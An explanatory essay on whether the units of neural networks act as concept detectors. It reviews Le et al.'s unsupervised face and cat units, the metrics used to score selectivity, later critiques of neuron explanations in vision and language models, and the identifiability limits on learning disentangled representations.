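They also measured selectivity, which Erhan's group had left for future work. For each feature, they varied a threshold and recorded the hit rate and the precision, which is the share of flagged pictures that belong to the category. A perfect ranking again gives an area of 1 under the curve. In the network trained on faces, the average area for telling faces from cars and motorbikes rose from 0.39 in the first layer to 0.86 in the second and 0.95 in the third. The third layers of the networks trained on motorbikes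 and cars reached 0.81 and 0.87.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because they owe much to the choice of training pictures. The upper filters of a network trained only on faces consist of pieces of faces, and motorbikes contain few of those. Lee and colleagues partly addressed this by training another network on a mixture of faces, cars, motorbikes and aeroplanes. They measured how uncertain the category remains once a unit is strongly active, which is 0 bits if the unit is active for one category only and 2 bits if all four are equally likely. The uncertainty fell from layer to layer, so the network had begun to sort the pictures by category without labels. But each category was still common in the training set, which consisted of tidy pictures of single objects.

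### One frame from each of ten million videos

Le and colleagues, who included Andrew Ng from Lee's group, used unsorted images. They took one 200-by-200-pixel colour frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. Faces appear in these frames at many positions, sizes and angles.

To estimate how common faces were, the team ran a face detector from OpenCV, an image-processing library, on 100,000 random patches of 60 by 60 pixels. It found faces in fewer than 3 percent of them. Each patch covers only 9 percent of a frame, so the share of frames containing a face was probably a good deal higher.

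Le and colleagues suspected that earlier methods had found little beyond edges and blobs partly because training took so long. To finish in a practical time, researchers had used small networks and small images, typically 32 by 32 pixels. The team therefore increased the dataset, image size, network size and computing power together. This was a sensible way to test whether face units could form, but it doesn't show which increases were necessary.

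### Filtering, pooling and normalisation

The network is an autoencoder made of three similar stages. Each stage performs three operations, so Le and colleagues describe the network as having nine layers.

The first operation is filtering, in which each unit computes a weighted sum over an 18-by-18 window of its input. The first stage takes the image's three colour channels as input. According to the slides from Le and colleagues' conference talk, each stage produces eight maps (grids of units covering the image), which become the input channels of the next stage.

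The second operation is pooling. Each pooling unit takes the filter units in a 5-by-5 neighbourhood of one map, squares their responses, adds the squares and takes the square root. If only one filter responds, with a strength of 5 or −5, the result is 5 whichever filter it was. The pooling unit's output therefore doesn't show which filter responded, but it stays the same when the picture changes slightly.

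The last step, contrast normalisation, subtracts a weighted average of the neighbouring activations from each unit's activation, then divides the result by the typical size of the results in the neighbourhood. Suppose three neighbouring units have activations of 10, 12 and 14 for a high-contrast picture, and 1, 1.2 and 1.4 for a low-contrast version. With equal weights, subtracting the average leaves −2, 0 and 2 in the first case and −0.2, 0 and 0.2 in the second. Dividing by the root mean square, 1.63 or 0.163, gives −1.22, 0 and 1.22 both times, so the next stage receives the same input at either contrast.

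Unlike Lee's network, Le et al.'s does not share weights between positions. With shared weights, pooling neighbouring copies of one filter can only make the response tolerate shifts. When each unit has its own weights, neighbouring units can learn to detect, for instance, edges at slightly different angles, and pooling them makes the response tolerate small rotations too. Le et al. chose unshared weights for this reason and because they thought them more biologically plausible.

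This choice made the network very large for its time, with about 1 billion adjustable weights when other large networks had around 10 million. Le and colleagues noted that the human visual cortex is still a million times larger in number of neurons and synapses.

### The training objective

In each stage, training adjusts the encoding weights W₁ and the decoding weights W₂ to minimise

Σᵢ ( ‖W₂W₁ᵀxᵢ − xᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀxᵢ)²) ).

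Here xᵢ is the stage's input for the i-th training image, and W₁ᵀxᵢ is the list of filter responses to it. Multiplying this list by W₂ gives the reconstruction. The first term is the squared reconstruction error, as in any autoencoder, and it keeps the responses informative about the image.

The second term is the sparsity penalty. Hⱼ is a fixed list of weights that picks out the filters in pool j, so Hⱼ(W₁ᵀxᵢ)² is the sum of their squared responses. The square root of that sum is the pooling unit's output, apart from ε, a small constant that keeps the expression smooth near zero. The penalty is the total output of all the pooling units multiplied by λ, which Le and colleagues set to 0.1.

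Olshausen and Field had penalised each weight in their code separately. When whole pools are penalised, training can also lower the penalty by placing filters that respond to the same pictures in the same pool. For example, suppose two filters respond to the same picture with strengths 3 and 4. Leaving out λ and ε, the penalty is √(9 + 16) = 5 if they are in the same pool and 3 + 4 = 7 if they are in different pools.

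Sharing a pool does not lower the penalty for filters that respond to different pictures. If one filter responds with strength 3 to one picture and another responds with strength 4 to a second picture, the penalty over both pictures is 3 + 4 = 7, whether or not the filters share a pool. The pools are fixed, so training can only group filters by changing their weights.

In photographs, for example, an edge filter and a slightly shifted copy of it tend to respond strongly to the same patches, while a filter at another angle responds to different ones. A unit that pools the first two filters responds to an edge at a given angle over a small range of positions, much like the complex cells that Hubel and Wiesel found.

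The second stage applies the same procedure to the normalised output of the first, and the third does the same with the normalised output of the second. Le and colleagues trained all three stages together by minimising the sum of their objectives, whereas Hinton and the Montréal group had trained one layer at a time.

### A thousand machines for three days

The network was so large that a single copy took up 169 machines with 16 processor cores each. Because each filter connected only to a small window, one machine could hold the weights for one region of the image and needed little data from the others.

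The team ran five such copies at once, each on a fifth of the training frames. Each copy fetched the current weights from a group of central servers, computed the gradient on 100 images, sent it back and continued without waiting for the others, so a slow machine delayed only its own copy. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) describes the software, called DistBelief. Training took three days on 1,000 machines according to Le et al.'s paper, or a week according to the slides.

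### Searching for the best unit

To test whether any unit had become selective for faces, Le and colleagues assembled 37,000 labelled images. Of these, 13,026 were photographs of unaligned faces from the Labeled Faces in the Wild dataset, and the other 23,974 were random pictures from ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. The team resized all the images to fit the area that a top-layer unit covers.

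Le et al. recorded each unit's lowest and highest activation over the test images and tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds between the two. At each threshold, they computed the share of all 37,000 images that the unit classified correctly. The unit's score was the highest of these 20 accuracies, and they reported the unit with the highest score.

The best unit classified 81.7 percent of the test images correctly. A rule that always answers "no face" would be right 64.8 percent of the time, because most of the images contain no face. The unit made about 6,800 mistakes, compared with 13,026 for that rule. Its activations were mostly above zero for faces and mostly below zero for other images, with some overlap.

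The search could have found a fairly good unit by luck, because it tried every unit at 20 thresholds and kept the best result. Le and colleagues ran the same search on the untrained network, with its random initial weights, and the best unit scored 67.0 percent. Luck and the untrained architecture together explain only about 2 of the 17 points by which the trained unit beat the rule of always answering "no".

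### Pictures, shifts and turned heads

The team next checked what the best-performing unit responded to. They displayed the 48 test images that activated it most and ran activation maximisation with the norm of the input fixed at 1. Both methods produced faces, and Le and colleagues took this as confirmation that the unit had learned the concept of a face.

They pointed out that the two methods have different weaknesses. The most activating photographs may rank highly because of accidental details, while the computed picture may be a local peak. Using both methods is better than using either alone, but 48 photographs is still a small sample, less than half a percent of the faces in the test set.

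To test invariance, the team moved and resized ten face images and used photographs of ten people turning their heads, up to a full profile. The plots in the slides cover shifts of up to 20 pixels, sizes from 0.4 to 1.6 times the original, and rotations of up to 90 degrees. Le and colleagues judged the unit robust to all of these changes. Tolerance for turned heads is the most interesting result, because a profile shares few pixels with a frontal view and nobody had built this tolerance into the network.

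The evidence for it is thin, however. The plots show the average response to ten faces, so they could hide the unit's failure to respond to one of those faces when it was turned. The team also didn't measure how accurately the unit separated turned, shrunken or shifted faces from other pictures.

### Cats, bodies and the controls

Le and colleagues noticed that human bodies and pets were very common in the YouTube frames, so they also searched for units that respond to them. The cat test had 10,000 pictures of cat faces and 18,409 random pictures from ImageNet. For human bodies, they took 13,026 pictures with people and 23,974 without from a dataset for testing pedestrian detectors. All three tests have the same proportion of positive examples, so always answering "no" scores 64.8 percent on each.

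The table gives the accuracy of the best unit or filter for each concept.

| | Faces | Human bodies | Cat faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best unit with random weights | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Best linear filter | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Best first-layer unit | 71.0% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| **Best unit in the trained network** | **81.7%** | **76.8%** | **74.6%** |
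| Best unit without contrast normalisation | 78.5% | 71.8% | 69.3% |
| Best unit after removing training images with faces | 72.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Ordinary autoencoder, three layers | 72.3% | 71.2% | 67.5% |
| Ordinary autoencoder, six layers | 70.9% | 69.8% | 68.3% |
| K-means | 72.5% | 69.3% | 68.5% |

The paper is slightly inconsistent about some of these figures. Elsewhere it gives 76.7 percent for the body unit, 74.8 percent for the cat unit and 67.2 percent for the best linear filter on cats.

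The linear filter is the strongest of the simple baselines. Le and colleagues drew 100,000 random patches from the training images, each the size of a test image. They compared every patch with every test image by cosine similarity and kept the patch that best separated faces from other pictures. Used as a template, that patch classifies 74.0 percent of the face test images correctly. The trained units outperform the linear filter by 7.7 points for faces, 8.7 for bodies and 6.8 for cats. These gains are real, but much smaller than a comparison with the 64.8 percent baseline suggests.

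Depth helped this network, since its best first-layer unit did worse than the template and its best unit overall did better. But adding layers was not enough by itself, because an ordinary autoencoder with six layers did worse on faces and bodies than one with three. Like this network, the ordinary autoencoders had local connections and trained on 1,000 machines for three days, so their lower scores must come from other differences in design.

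Contrast normalisation was one of the design differences that mattered. When the team retrained the network without it, the best units lost between 3 and 5 points. They didn't test a version without pooling, so its contribution is unknown. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) report in their appendix that changing the size of the filter windows or the number of maps made little difference.

In the most informative control, the team ran the OpenCV face detector over the training images, removed every image in which it found a face, and retrained the network. The best unit's accuracy on faces fell from 81.7 to 72.5 percent, slightly below the linear filter's. So the network had to be trained on faces to develop a unit that detected them as well as the original did.

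The control has two flaws. An automatic detector misses some faces, so a few probably remained in the training set, which would make the drop look too small. Removing images with faces also removes many images of bodies, clothes and rooms, which could make the drop look too large, and Le and colleagues don't say how many images they lost. Neither flaw seems likely to explain a loss of 9 points, about half of the unit's lead over always answering "no".

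The team ran no such control for cats or bodies. They chose all three concepts because they knew, or suspected, that these were common in the videos, so their results don't show how often a search for a less common concept would succeed.

### Better classification from unlabelled images

Le and colleagues also tested whether features learned without labels help a network classify objects. They trained a network of the same kind on unlabelled images from YouTube and ImageNet, added a classifier for each ImageNet category on top, and fine-tuned the whole network with labels. For comparison, they trained the same network from random weights on labelled images only.

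| | 10,000 categories | 22,000 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result | 16.7% | 9.3% |
| Without pre-training | 16.1% | 13.6% |
| With pre-training | 19.2% | 15.8% |

On 22,000 categories, where random guessing would be right less than 0.005 percent of the time, the pre-trained network improved on the best earlier result by 6.5 percentage points, which Le and colleagues describe as a relative improvement of 70 percent. The network without pre-training gained 4.3 points, so about two thirds of the advance came from the large network and its labelled training, and one third from the unlabelled images. On 10,000 categories, the network beat the earlier record only with pre-training. The comparison with earlier work is approximate because the other groups divided the images into training and test sets differently.

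These figures support the finding of Erhan et al. that pre-training helps classification, at a much larger scale and on ordinary photographs. They provide little information about the face, cat and body units, because fine-tuning changed all the layers and the classifiers could use every unit at the top.

### "The cat neuron" and its successors

The work became popularly known for its "cat neuron", although the paper is mostly about faces and the cat unit had the lowest accuracy of the three. Google's web page for the paper also put cats first, in a picture captioned "Cat and face detectors".

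Others cared more about the computing power. In the week of the conference, a Google employee wrote in Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google* that the work would matter far more in the long term than the company's self-driving cars. He concluded that raw computation had become the main limit on machine learning, which he thought it had not been for the previous twenty years. He was also struck that the face unit had emerged simply as a compact way to reconstruct images, but he acknowledged that the network still misclassified about 85 percent of the ImageNet pictures.

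Other work from Ng's group at Stanford suggested that neither this algorithm nor a thousand machines was essential. In *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Coates, Karpathy and Ng used K-means, a much simpler method. It represents each image patch as a scaled copy of a single filter and adjusts the filters to minimise the squared error. They used 57 million greyscale patches of 32 by 32 pixels, cut at random places and scales from the thumbnails of 1.4 million YouTube videos. They estimated that far fewer than one patch in a thousand contained a well-framed face.

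The team first used K-means to learn 6,400 filters from pieces of 8 by 8 pixels. To form each pool, they started from a random filter and added every filter close to it, then every filter close to one of those, and so on up to a limit. A chain of small steps could connect edges some distance apart. Each pool's output was the largest response among its filters. A patch contains 16 pieces and the team kept 128 pools, which gives 2,048 numbers per patch. Running K-means again on these numbers produced 150,000 second-layer filters. The whole procedure took three days on 30 machines.

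Like Le and colleagues, Coates and colleagues then searched for face units with a labelled collection, but they scored each unit by the area under its precision-recall curve. The best second-layer filter, learned without labels, scored 86 percent, while a linear classifier trained on labelled pictures scored 77 percent. More complex supervised detectors might well have beaten both, and Coates and colleagues had also used labels to pick the best filter from 150,000 candidates.

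The layers made a large difference here too. When the team applied K-means directly to whole patches, it learned only edges and arcs, the best of which scored about 45 percent. Even on a smaller collection with more faces, the direct method reached only 64 percent. This fits the weak K-means result in the table above, since Le and colleagues had also applied K-means directly to whole images, shrunk to 40 by 40 pixels.

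A year later, training at the scale of Le et al. had also become much cheaper. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) used a few servers with graphics processors (GPUs), which perform many simple calculations in parallel. They could train networks with 1 billion parameters on 3 machines in a couple of days, and networks with more than 11 billion on 16 machines. The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* (2013) presented this as good news for institutions that could not afford a cluster of 1,000 machines.

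## Did those units deserve to be called detectors?

Le and colleagues scored each unit by its accuracy on a labelled test set, while the Stanford group that used K-means scored its filters by the area under a precision-recall curve. Other researchers have used other measures. A unit can do very well on one measure and badly on another, so whether it counts as a detector depends partly on which measure the researcher chooses.

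### Ways to score a unit

The table applies the common measures to the invented cat unit from the first section. The unit's activations were 3.1, 2.4, 1.9 and 0.4 for four pictures of cats, and 2.0, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0 and 0 for six other pictures. The threshold is 1.5 for measures that need one.

| Measure | Formula | Invented cat unit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct answers / all pictures | 8/10 = 80% |
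| Hit rate | flagged cats / all cats | 3/4 = 75% |
| False-alarm rate | flagged others / all others | 1/6 = 17% |
| Precision among the top k pictures | cats in the top k / k | 2/3 = 67% for k = 3 |
| Class-conditional mean selectivity | (mean for cats − mean for others) / (mean for cats + mean for others) | (1.95 − 0.53) / (1.95 + 0.53) = 0.57 |
| Informedness | hit rate + specificity − 1 | 0.75 + 0.83 − 1 = 0.58 |
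| Complete separation | lowest cat above highest other? | 0.4 is below 2.0, so no |

Specificity is the share of non-cat pictures that the unit does not flag, so informedness equals the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Informedness is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a unit that flags cat and non-cat pictures equally often. Complete separation is the strictest test, because it requires a threshold that classifies every picture correctly. A graded version counts the cat pictures that score above every non-cat picture, which here is 2 of 4.

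Accuracy can miss important differences between thresholds. The invented unit is 80 percent accurate at thresholds of 2.2, 1.5 and 0.35, but its informedness rises from 0.50 to 0.58 to 0.67. Accuracy also depends on how many cats the test set contains.

A more extreme case is a unit that, when shown 1,000 cats and 9,000 other pictures, has an activation of 10 for 60 of the cats and 0 for everything else. Its top 60 pictures are all cats, its class-conditional mean selectivity is a perfect 1, and its accuracy is 90.6 percent. But it misses 94 percent of the cats, and its informedness is 0.06. Conversely, a unit with an activation of 1.1 for every cat and 1.0 for everything else separates the two completely, yet its class-conditional mean selectivity is only 0.05. Gale and colleagues make the same two points with their own invented data.

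### The face unit's errors

Le and colleagues didn't report how many of the face unit's errors were missed faces and how many were false alarms, so we can only calculate a range for its informedness. If every error was a missed face, the unit found 48 percent of the faces and raised no false alarms. If every error was a false alarm, it found all the faces and wrongly flagged 28 percent of the other pictures. Its informedness was therefore between 0.48 and 0.72. The ranges for the body and cat units are wider.

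| Best unit for | Errors | Hit rate if all errors were misses | False-alarm rate if all errors were false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | about 6,800 of 37,000 | 48% | 28% |
| Human bodies | about 8,600 of 37,000 | 34% | 36% |
| Cat faces | about 7,200 of 28,409 | 28% | 39% |

More than a third of the images in the face test were faces. Where faces are rarer, most of the images the unit flags could be something else. Suppose the unit missed 18.3 percent of faces and wrongly flagged 18.3 percent of other images, which fits its reported accuracy of 81.7 percent. Among 10,000 images of which 3 percent are faces, it would flag 245 of the 300 faces and 1,775 of the 9,700 other images. Only about 12 percent of the flagged images would be faces, compared with 71 percent on the test set. A rule that always answers "no face" would be correct for 97 percent of these 10,000 images, while the unit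 would be correct for 81.7 percent.

The 12 percent depends heavily on how the errors are assumed to split between misses and false alarms. If all the errors on the test set were misses, every alarm would be right. If they were all false alarms, only about 10 percent of alarms would be right. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but it would also lose some hits.

The team called the test images a hold-out set but used them to choose the unit and its threshold. Luck in that selection probably added little to the measured accuracy, as the search of the untrained network suggested. With 37,000 images, the standard error of the accuracy is about 0.2 percentage points. Even the luckiest of a million equally good candidates would gain only about five standard errors, or 1 point.

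A bigger problem is that the faces came from Labeled Faces in the Wild and the other pictures from ImageNet. Photographs in Labeled Faces in the Wild typically show one face near the centre at a fairly constant size, while ImageNet pictures show all sorts of objects and backgrounds. A unit that responded to a large pale shape in the middle of the picture could do quite well on this test. The best linear filter, a single patch of a video frame, improved on always answering "no" by more than half as much as the trained unit did.

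The distractors may also have made the unit look worse than it was. Random ImageNet pictures sometimes include people, and the team doesn't mention removing those pictures, so some of the "false alarms" may have been faces.

Two results suggest that framing and background don't fully explain the units' accuracy. The network retrained without faces scored 9 points lower on the same test. In the test for human bodies, the pictures with and without bodies came from the same pedestrian dataset, yet the trained unit's lead over the best linear filter was larger than in any other test.

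The face unit was clearly selective for faces, or for something that usually comes with them, but it was a mediocre detector. It made 48 percent fewer errors than always answering "no", but only 30 percent fewer than the best linear filter.

### Butterflies in AlexNet

Gale and colleagues, including Bowers, compared the measures on 5,210 units from the last three hidden layers of AlexNet, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. No unit completely separated any category from the rest.

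Some measures still gave very high scores. In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 tested units had a class-conditional mean selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9 among their top 60 images.

The study looks most closely at a unit that responds to monarch butterflies. Of the 60 photographs that activated it most, 59 showed monarchs, and its class-conditional mean selectivity was 0.92. It qualifies as a monarch detector under a criterion from earlier work, which requires a precision above 0.75. But the collection has 1,241 monarchs, so a threshold that flags only those 60 photographs finds only 5 percent of them, and 72 of the monarchs did not activate the unit at all.

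At the threshold with the highest informedness, 0.82, the unit detected many more monarchs, but over 99 percent of the photographs it flagged showed something else. Gale and colleagues call this percentage the false-alarm rate, which is not the term's usual meaning. An informedness of 0.82 means that the unit flagged at most 18 percent of the photographs without monarchs. These still made up nearly all the flagged photographs because they outnumber the monarchs by 580 to 1, the same effect as in the face illustration.

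The butterfly unit's informedness was higher than 0.72, the most the face unit can have scored. The comparison is rough, because the tests differ and AlexNet's left out every photograph the network had misclassified. Still, Gale and colleagues declined to call the butterfly unit a detector, so by their standard the face unit would hardly qualify.

They accept that what counts as a detector is partly a matter of definition. One definition they consider reasonable requires a threshold at which the unit has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. The face unit almost certainly meets it on its own test set, where it would fail only if nearly all its errors were misses. In the illustration with 3 percent faces, it fails at the same threshold, with 245 hits and 1,775 false alarms. Whether a unit is a detector can therefore depend on the collection of pictures.

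Class-conditional mean selectivity was the least reliable of the measures. The hidden unit with the highest score, 0.94, had only 11 pictures of the relevant category among the 100 that activated it most. Another unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, although orangutans were the most common category among its top pictures.

The study also looked at units in two other classifiers, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, that earlier researchers had labelled bus detectors using a method called Network Dissection. The method takes the area of a picture where a unit is active and the area that shows the concept, and divides their overlap by the total area they cover together. A score of 0.04 is enough for the label. For each of these units, no more than 58 of the 100 images that activated it most strongly showed buses. That is far more than chance would produce, since only 0.3 percent of all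 the images showed buses, but at least 42 of the 100 showed something else.

Pictures produced by activation maximisation didn't settle the question either. Participants looked at 100 of them for each unit and said whether they showed a common object, animal or place.

| AlexNet layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Participants' name matched the top photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
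| Last convolutional layer | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% |
| First fully connected layer | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% |
| Output layer | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% |

The last column covers only the units in the column before it. Few hidden units had recognisable pictures, and even for those, the name people gave usually didn't match the photograph that activated the unit most. Participants saw dogs in one unit's pictures, and its most activating photograph did show a dog, but its class-conditional mean selectivity was highest for the category "monitor".

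Bowers and co-workers had found units that achieved complete separation in small networks trained to recall lists of words. One unit responded more strongly to every word containing the letter "j" than to any word without it. Such units appeared only when the network had to hold several words at once, and Bowers thinks they keep the words from blending together. AlexNet handles one picture at a time, which may explain the contrast, but Gale and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in size between the networks could also explain it.

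These findings apply only partly to networks trained without labels. They show that the two visual checks Le and colleagues used, strongly activating photographs and synthetic pictures, can't establish that a unit is a detector. They also give little reason to expect clean detectors from training without labels, since AlexNet's hidden units were imperfect at telling monarchs from everything else even though the network was trained to do so.

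But Gale and colleagues didn't test any network trained without labels, and they scored AlexNet's units only against ImageNet's categories, many of which are narrow. A unit could be an excellent detector of something ImageNet doesn't label, such as orange wings. They suggested that the butterfly unit responds to unknown features that are more common in pictures of monarchs. They also left open whether larger networks for text, or networks that generate images, contain more selective units.

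### The same neuron in four collections of text

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence from BERT, a language model that learned by filling in missing words in unlabelled text. The team ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model and looked at the ten sentences from each dataset that most activated a given neuron in its last layer.

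Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, it responded most strongly to sentences that described historical events and began with a date. In novels, it responded most strongly to sentences about people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Someone who looked at only one of these datasets could have confidently given the neuron a misleading name.

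Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both found one in 80 percent of the sets for neurons, 82 percent of the sets for random directions (arbitrary weighted combinations of neurons), and 14 percent of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. A pattern in a neuron's top examples is therefore not evidence that the neuron is special. Across the four datasets, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

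Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by the way BERT arranges sentences. It represents each sentence by 768 numbers, treated as a point in space, and similar sentences lie close together. The sentences farthest out in any direction tend to be neighbours, so they resemble each other whatever the direction represents. Each dataset fills its own region of the space, so the cluster farthest out in a given direction differs between datasets. Some of the patterns probably also came from the annotators, who differed a lot in how readily they saw them.

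The study did find some consistent meaning. The team sorted the sentences in each dataset into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. For 1.9 percent of neuron-word pairs, it did so in all four datasets. That is a small share, but chance would produce far fewer than one such pair in a million.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), a study of language models, argues that the illusion is less likely when examples come from a varied collection of text. Its corpus contained many kinds of text, and each neuron's top examples came from at least two of them. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron responds most strongly in only one kind of text. Le and colleagues took their 48 top pictures from a single test set in which a third of the pictures were faces. Their synthetic picture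 didn't depend on that test set, which makes the name "face unit" more credible.

### Does a description predict what a unit does?

A stricter test asks whether a unit's description predicts its activations on new inputs. In the usual procedure, a language model reads texts that activate the unit and writes a short description, and a model then uses the description to guess the unit's activations elsewhere. *NeuronScope* (2026) defines the score as

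Score = Corr(â(x), a(x)),

the correlation between the predicted activation â and the real activation a over texts x that played no part in writing the description. It is 1 if the two rise and fall in proportion and 0 if they are unrelated.

How well a neuron's description holds up depends heavily on the test texts. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 neurons from the older language model GPT-2 XL whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. On average, a neuron responded to 64 percent of the phrases that fitted its description, and only half of the phrases that activated it fitted the description.

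Huang and colleagues trace the high scores to a test with just ten texts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. If a neuron responds only to "2000" but its description says "2000 and 2001", the mistake would almost never show up, because random texts hardly ever contain "2001".

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether 18 measures give a lower score when a concept is too narrow or too broad, as a useful measure should. They took the correct concept for a unit and either removed half of its labels at random, to make it too narrow, or doubled the number of labels by adding random ones, to make it too broad. Accuracy failed, as did the difference between mean activations and the share of top examples that fit the concept. That share doesn't distinguish "pet" from "animal" for a unit that responds only to pets, because all the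 unit's top pictures fit both.

Informedness has the same kind of weakness for rare concepts. Suppose a perfect cat unit is tested on 10,000 pictures, 10 of which show cats, and 5 of those 10 lose their labels. The hit rate stays at 100 percent and the false-alarm rate rises to 5 in 9,995, so informedness only drops from 1 to 0.9995, while precision at the same threshold falls from 100 to 50 percent. Five measures passed both checks, including ordinary correlation, which was also best at identifying the right concept for units whose role was already known. But correlation also failed when top examples made up half of the test. Gale and colleagues' preference for hit rates and false alarms over top examples still seems right, but rare concepts require precision as well.

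*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in a newer language model, Llama 3.1. Many descriptions that predicted activations well had low purity, meaning that unrelated texts also activated the neuron strongly. The best-scoring tenth of the descriptions even had slightly lower purity than average.

Much recent work tests not neurons but features, meaning directions that a sparse autoencoder has extracted from a model's activations. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured something close to a hit rate. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 texts that activated the feature, had it write 10 similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts also activated the feature.

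Of 1,347 features with good descriptions, only 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer. Human judges found 79 percent of the unsuccessful texts indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83 percent for other real examples, so the quality of the texts does not explain these failures. The results probably overstate the features' performance somewhat, because Tian and colleagues had to leave out about four fifths of the features they sampled, many of which were rare or depended on longer context.

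One known cause of such gaps is absorption, in which a narrower feature takes over some of a broader feature's cases. For example, a "mathematics" feature may not activate on algebra because a separate "algebra" feature activates instead. *DECODE* (2026) points out that testing one feature at a time misses this, because the feature looks clean on its own.

A description can also be accurate without being specific. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalysed 722 features that people had described by hand and found that 82.1 percent shared their description with at least one other feature. The description "plural nouns" applied to 101 of them. A feature that responds to plural nouns therefore may not be the only place where the model represents them.

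Current tests are designed to close these gaps. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses one set of articles to write descriptions and another to test them, and includes texts that activate a similar feature but not the one under test. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) builds new inputs from the supposed concept and checks whether the neuron responds. A comparable test of the face unit would have used dogs' faces, the backs of heads and centred round objects as distractors.

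### What a weak detector still shows

Someone looking for a concept inside a network may not need a good detector. A unit that makes many mistakes can still carry information about faces, which means the network contains that information. In the illustration where 3 percent of inputs are faces, the chance that an input is a face rises to 12 percent when the unit signals a face and falls to 0.7 percent when it doesn't.

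This is correct, but information about a concept is easy to find. The pixels already contain all of it, and the best linear filter picked up some of it with a single patch. Huang and colleagues had the same difficulty when they combined neurons. They used the F1 score, which is high only if the neurons respond to most phrases that fit the description and to few others. With 16 neurons chosen for their similar descriptions, the score rose from 0.60 to 0.73. With randomly chosen neurons it rose from 0.29 to 0.69, so the lead of the neurons chosen by description shrank from 0.31 to 0.04. If almost any group of neurons can be trained to signal a concept, a weak signal in one of them is little evidence of how the network represents that concept.

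A weak detector is better evidence of learning when it clearly outperforms detectors taken from the raw input or the untrained network. The face unit does, and the result of retraining without faces makes it likely that the network learned something about faces from unlabelled frames. Neither result shows whether it learned to respond to faces specifically or to features that faces share with other things.

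## Why would a network form such a unit when nobody asks for it?

Le et al.'s network learned something about faces although its training error has no term for them. The usual explanation is that the things people have names for are often useful for rebuilding or predicting data. Erhan and colleagues gave the core of this explanation in their 2010 paper on pre-training. Applied to single units, the argument is:

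1. Training without labels makes the layers represent the dominant factors of variation in the data, meaning the main ways in which examples differ from each other.
2. Some of these factors coincide with categories that people use.
3. So some units come to track those categories.

The two premises are close to what Erhan et al. wrote, but the conclusion about single units goes further than they did.

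They expressed the second premise in terms of probability, claiming that pre-training helps only to the extent that learning P(X) helps in learning P(Y|X). P(X) describes how common each possible input X is, and P(Y|X) is the probability of a label Y given that input. For example, photographs of cats and cars form two fairly separate groups, so a network that has learned P(X) can probably already distinguish them, and a few labels are enough to identify which group is "cat". If Y is instead whether someone took the photograph on an odd or an even date, P(X) is the same but contains no information about Y.

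The first premise is plausible, but the training error determines which factors count as dominant. Suppose a network has to rebuild 200-by-200-pixel pictures. If it misses a change in lighting that shifts all 40,000 pixels by 0.1, the squared error grows by 400. If it misses a pair of closed eyes that changes 200 pixels by 0.5, the error grows by only 50, although most people would notice the eyes first. How often something occurs also matters. When Le et al. removed faces from the training images, their best face unit got much worse.

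The second premise holds for only some categories. Cats share fur, ears and whiskers, and a network can represent features that occur together more efficiently as a group. Weeds have little in common except that gardeners don't want them, so grouping them would not help a network trained only on pictures.

Even if both premises are true, a network doesn't have to form a unit for cats. It can represent the difference between cats and cars as a pattern across many units, none of which responds mainly to cats.

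### Two factors and a 45-degree turn

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that unlabelled data alone cannot close this gap. The paper assumes that a few independent factors z, such as the age and expression of a face, generate each observation x. A representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one unit.

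Their theorem applies to any set z of two or more independent factors with a probability density. For any such z, there are infinitely many one-to-one transformations f that leave its distribution unchanged, although each component of f(z) depends on every component of z. Someone who sees only the observations can't tell whether z or f(z) generated them. A representation that is disentangled with respect to z is thoroughly mixed with respect to f(z), and vice versa.

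This is easiest to see with two Gaussian factors. Let z₁ be a person's age and z₂ how much they smile, both scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) · exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

A face with z = (1, 2) becomes u = (2.12, 0.71). The sum of squares is 5 in both cases, so the density is the same, and this holds for every face. The new variables are therefore also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. A decoder that first undoes the rotation produces the same faces from u as the original decoder produced from z.

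A network whose units compute z₁ and z₂ has one unit for age and one for smiling. If the units compute u₁ and u₂ instead, one rises with both age and smiling, and the other rises with smiling and falls with age. Both networks fit the data equally well, but only in the first does each unit match a single concept that people have a name for.

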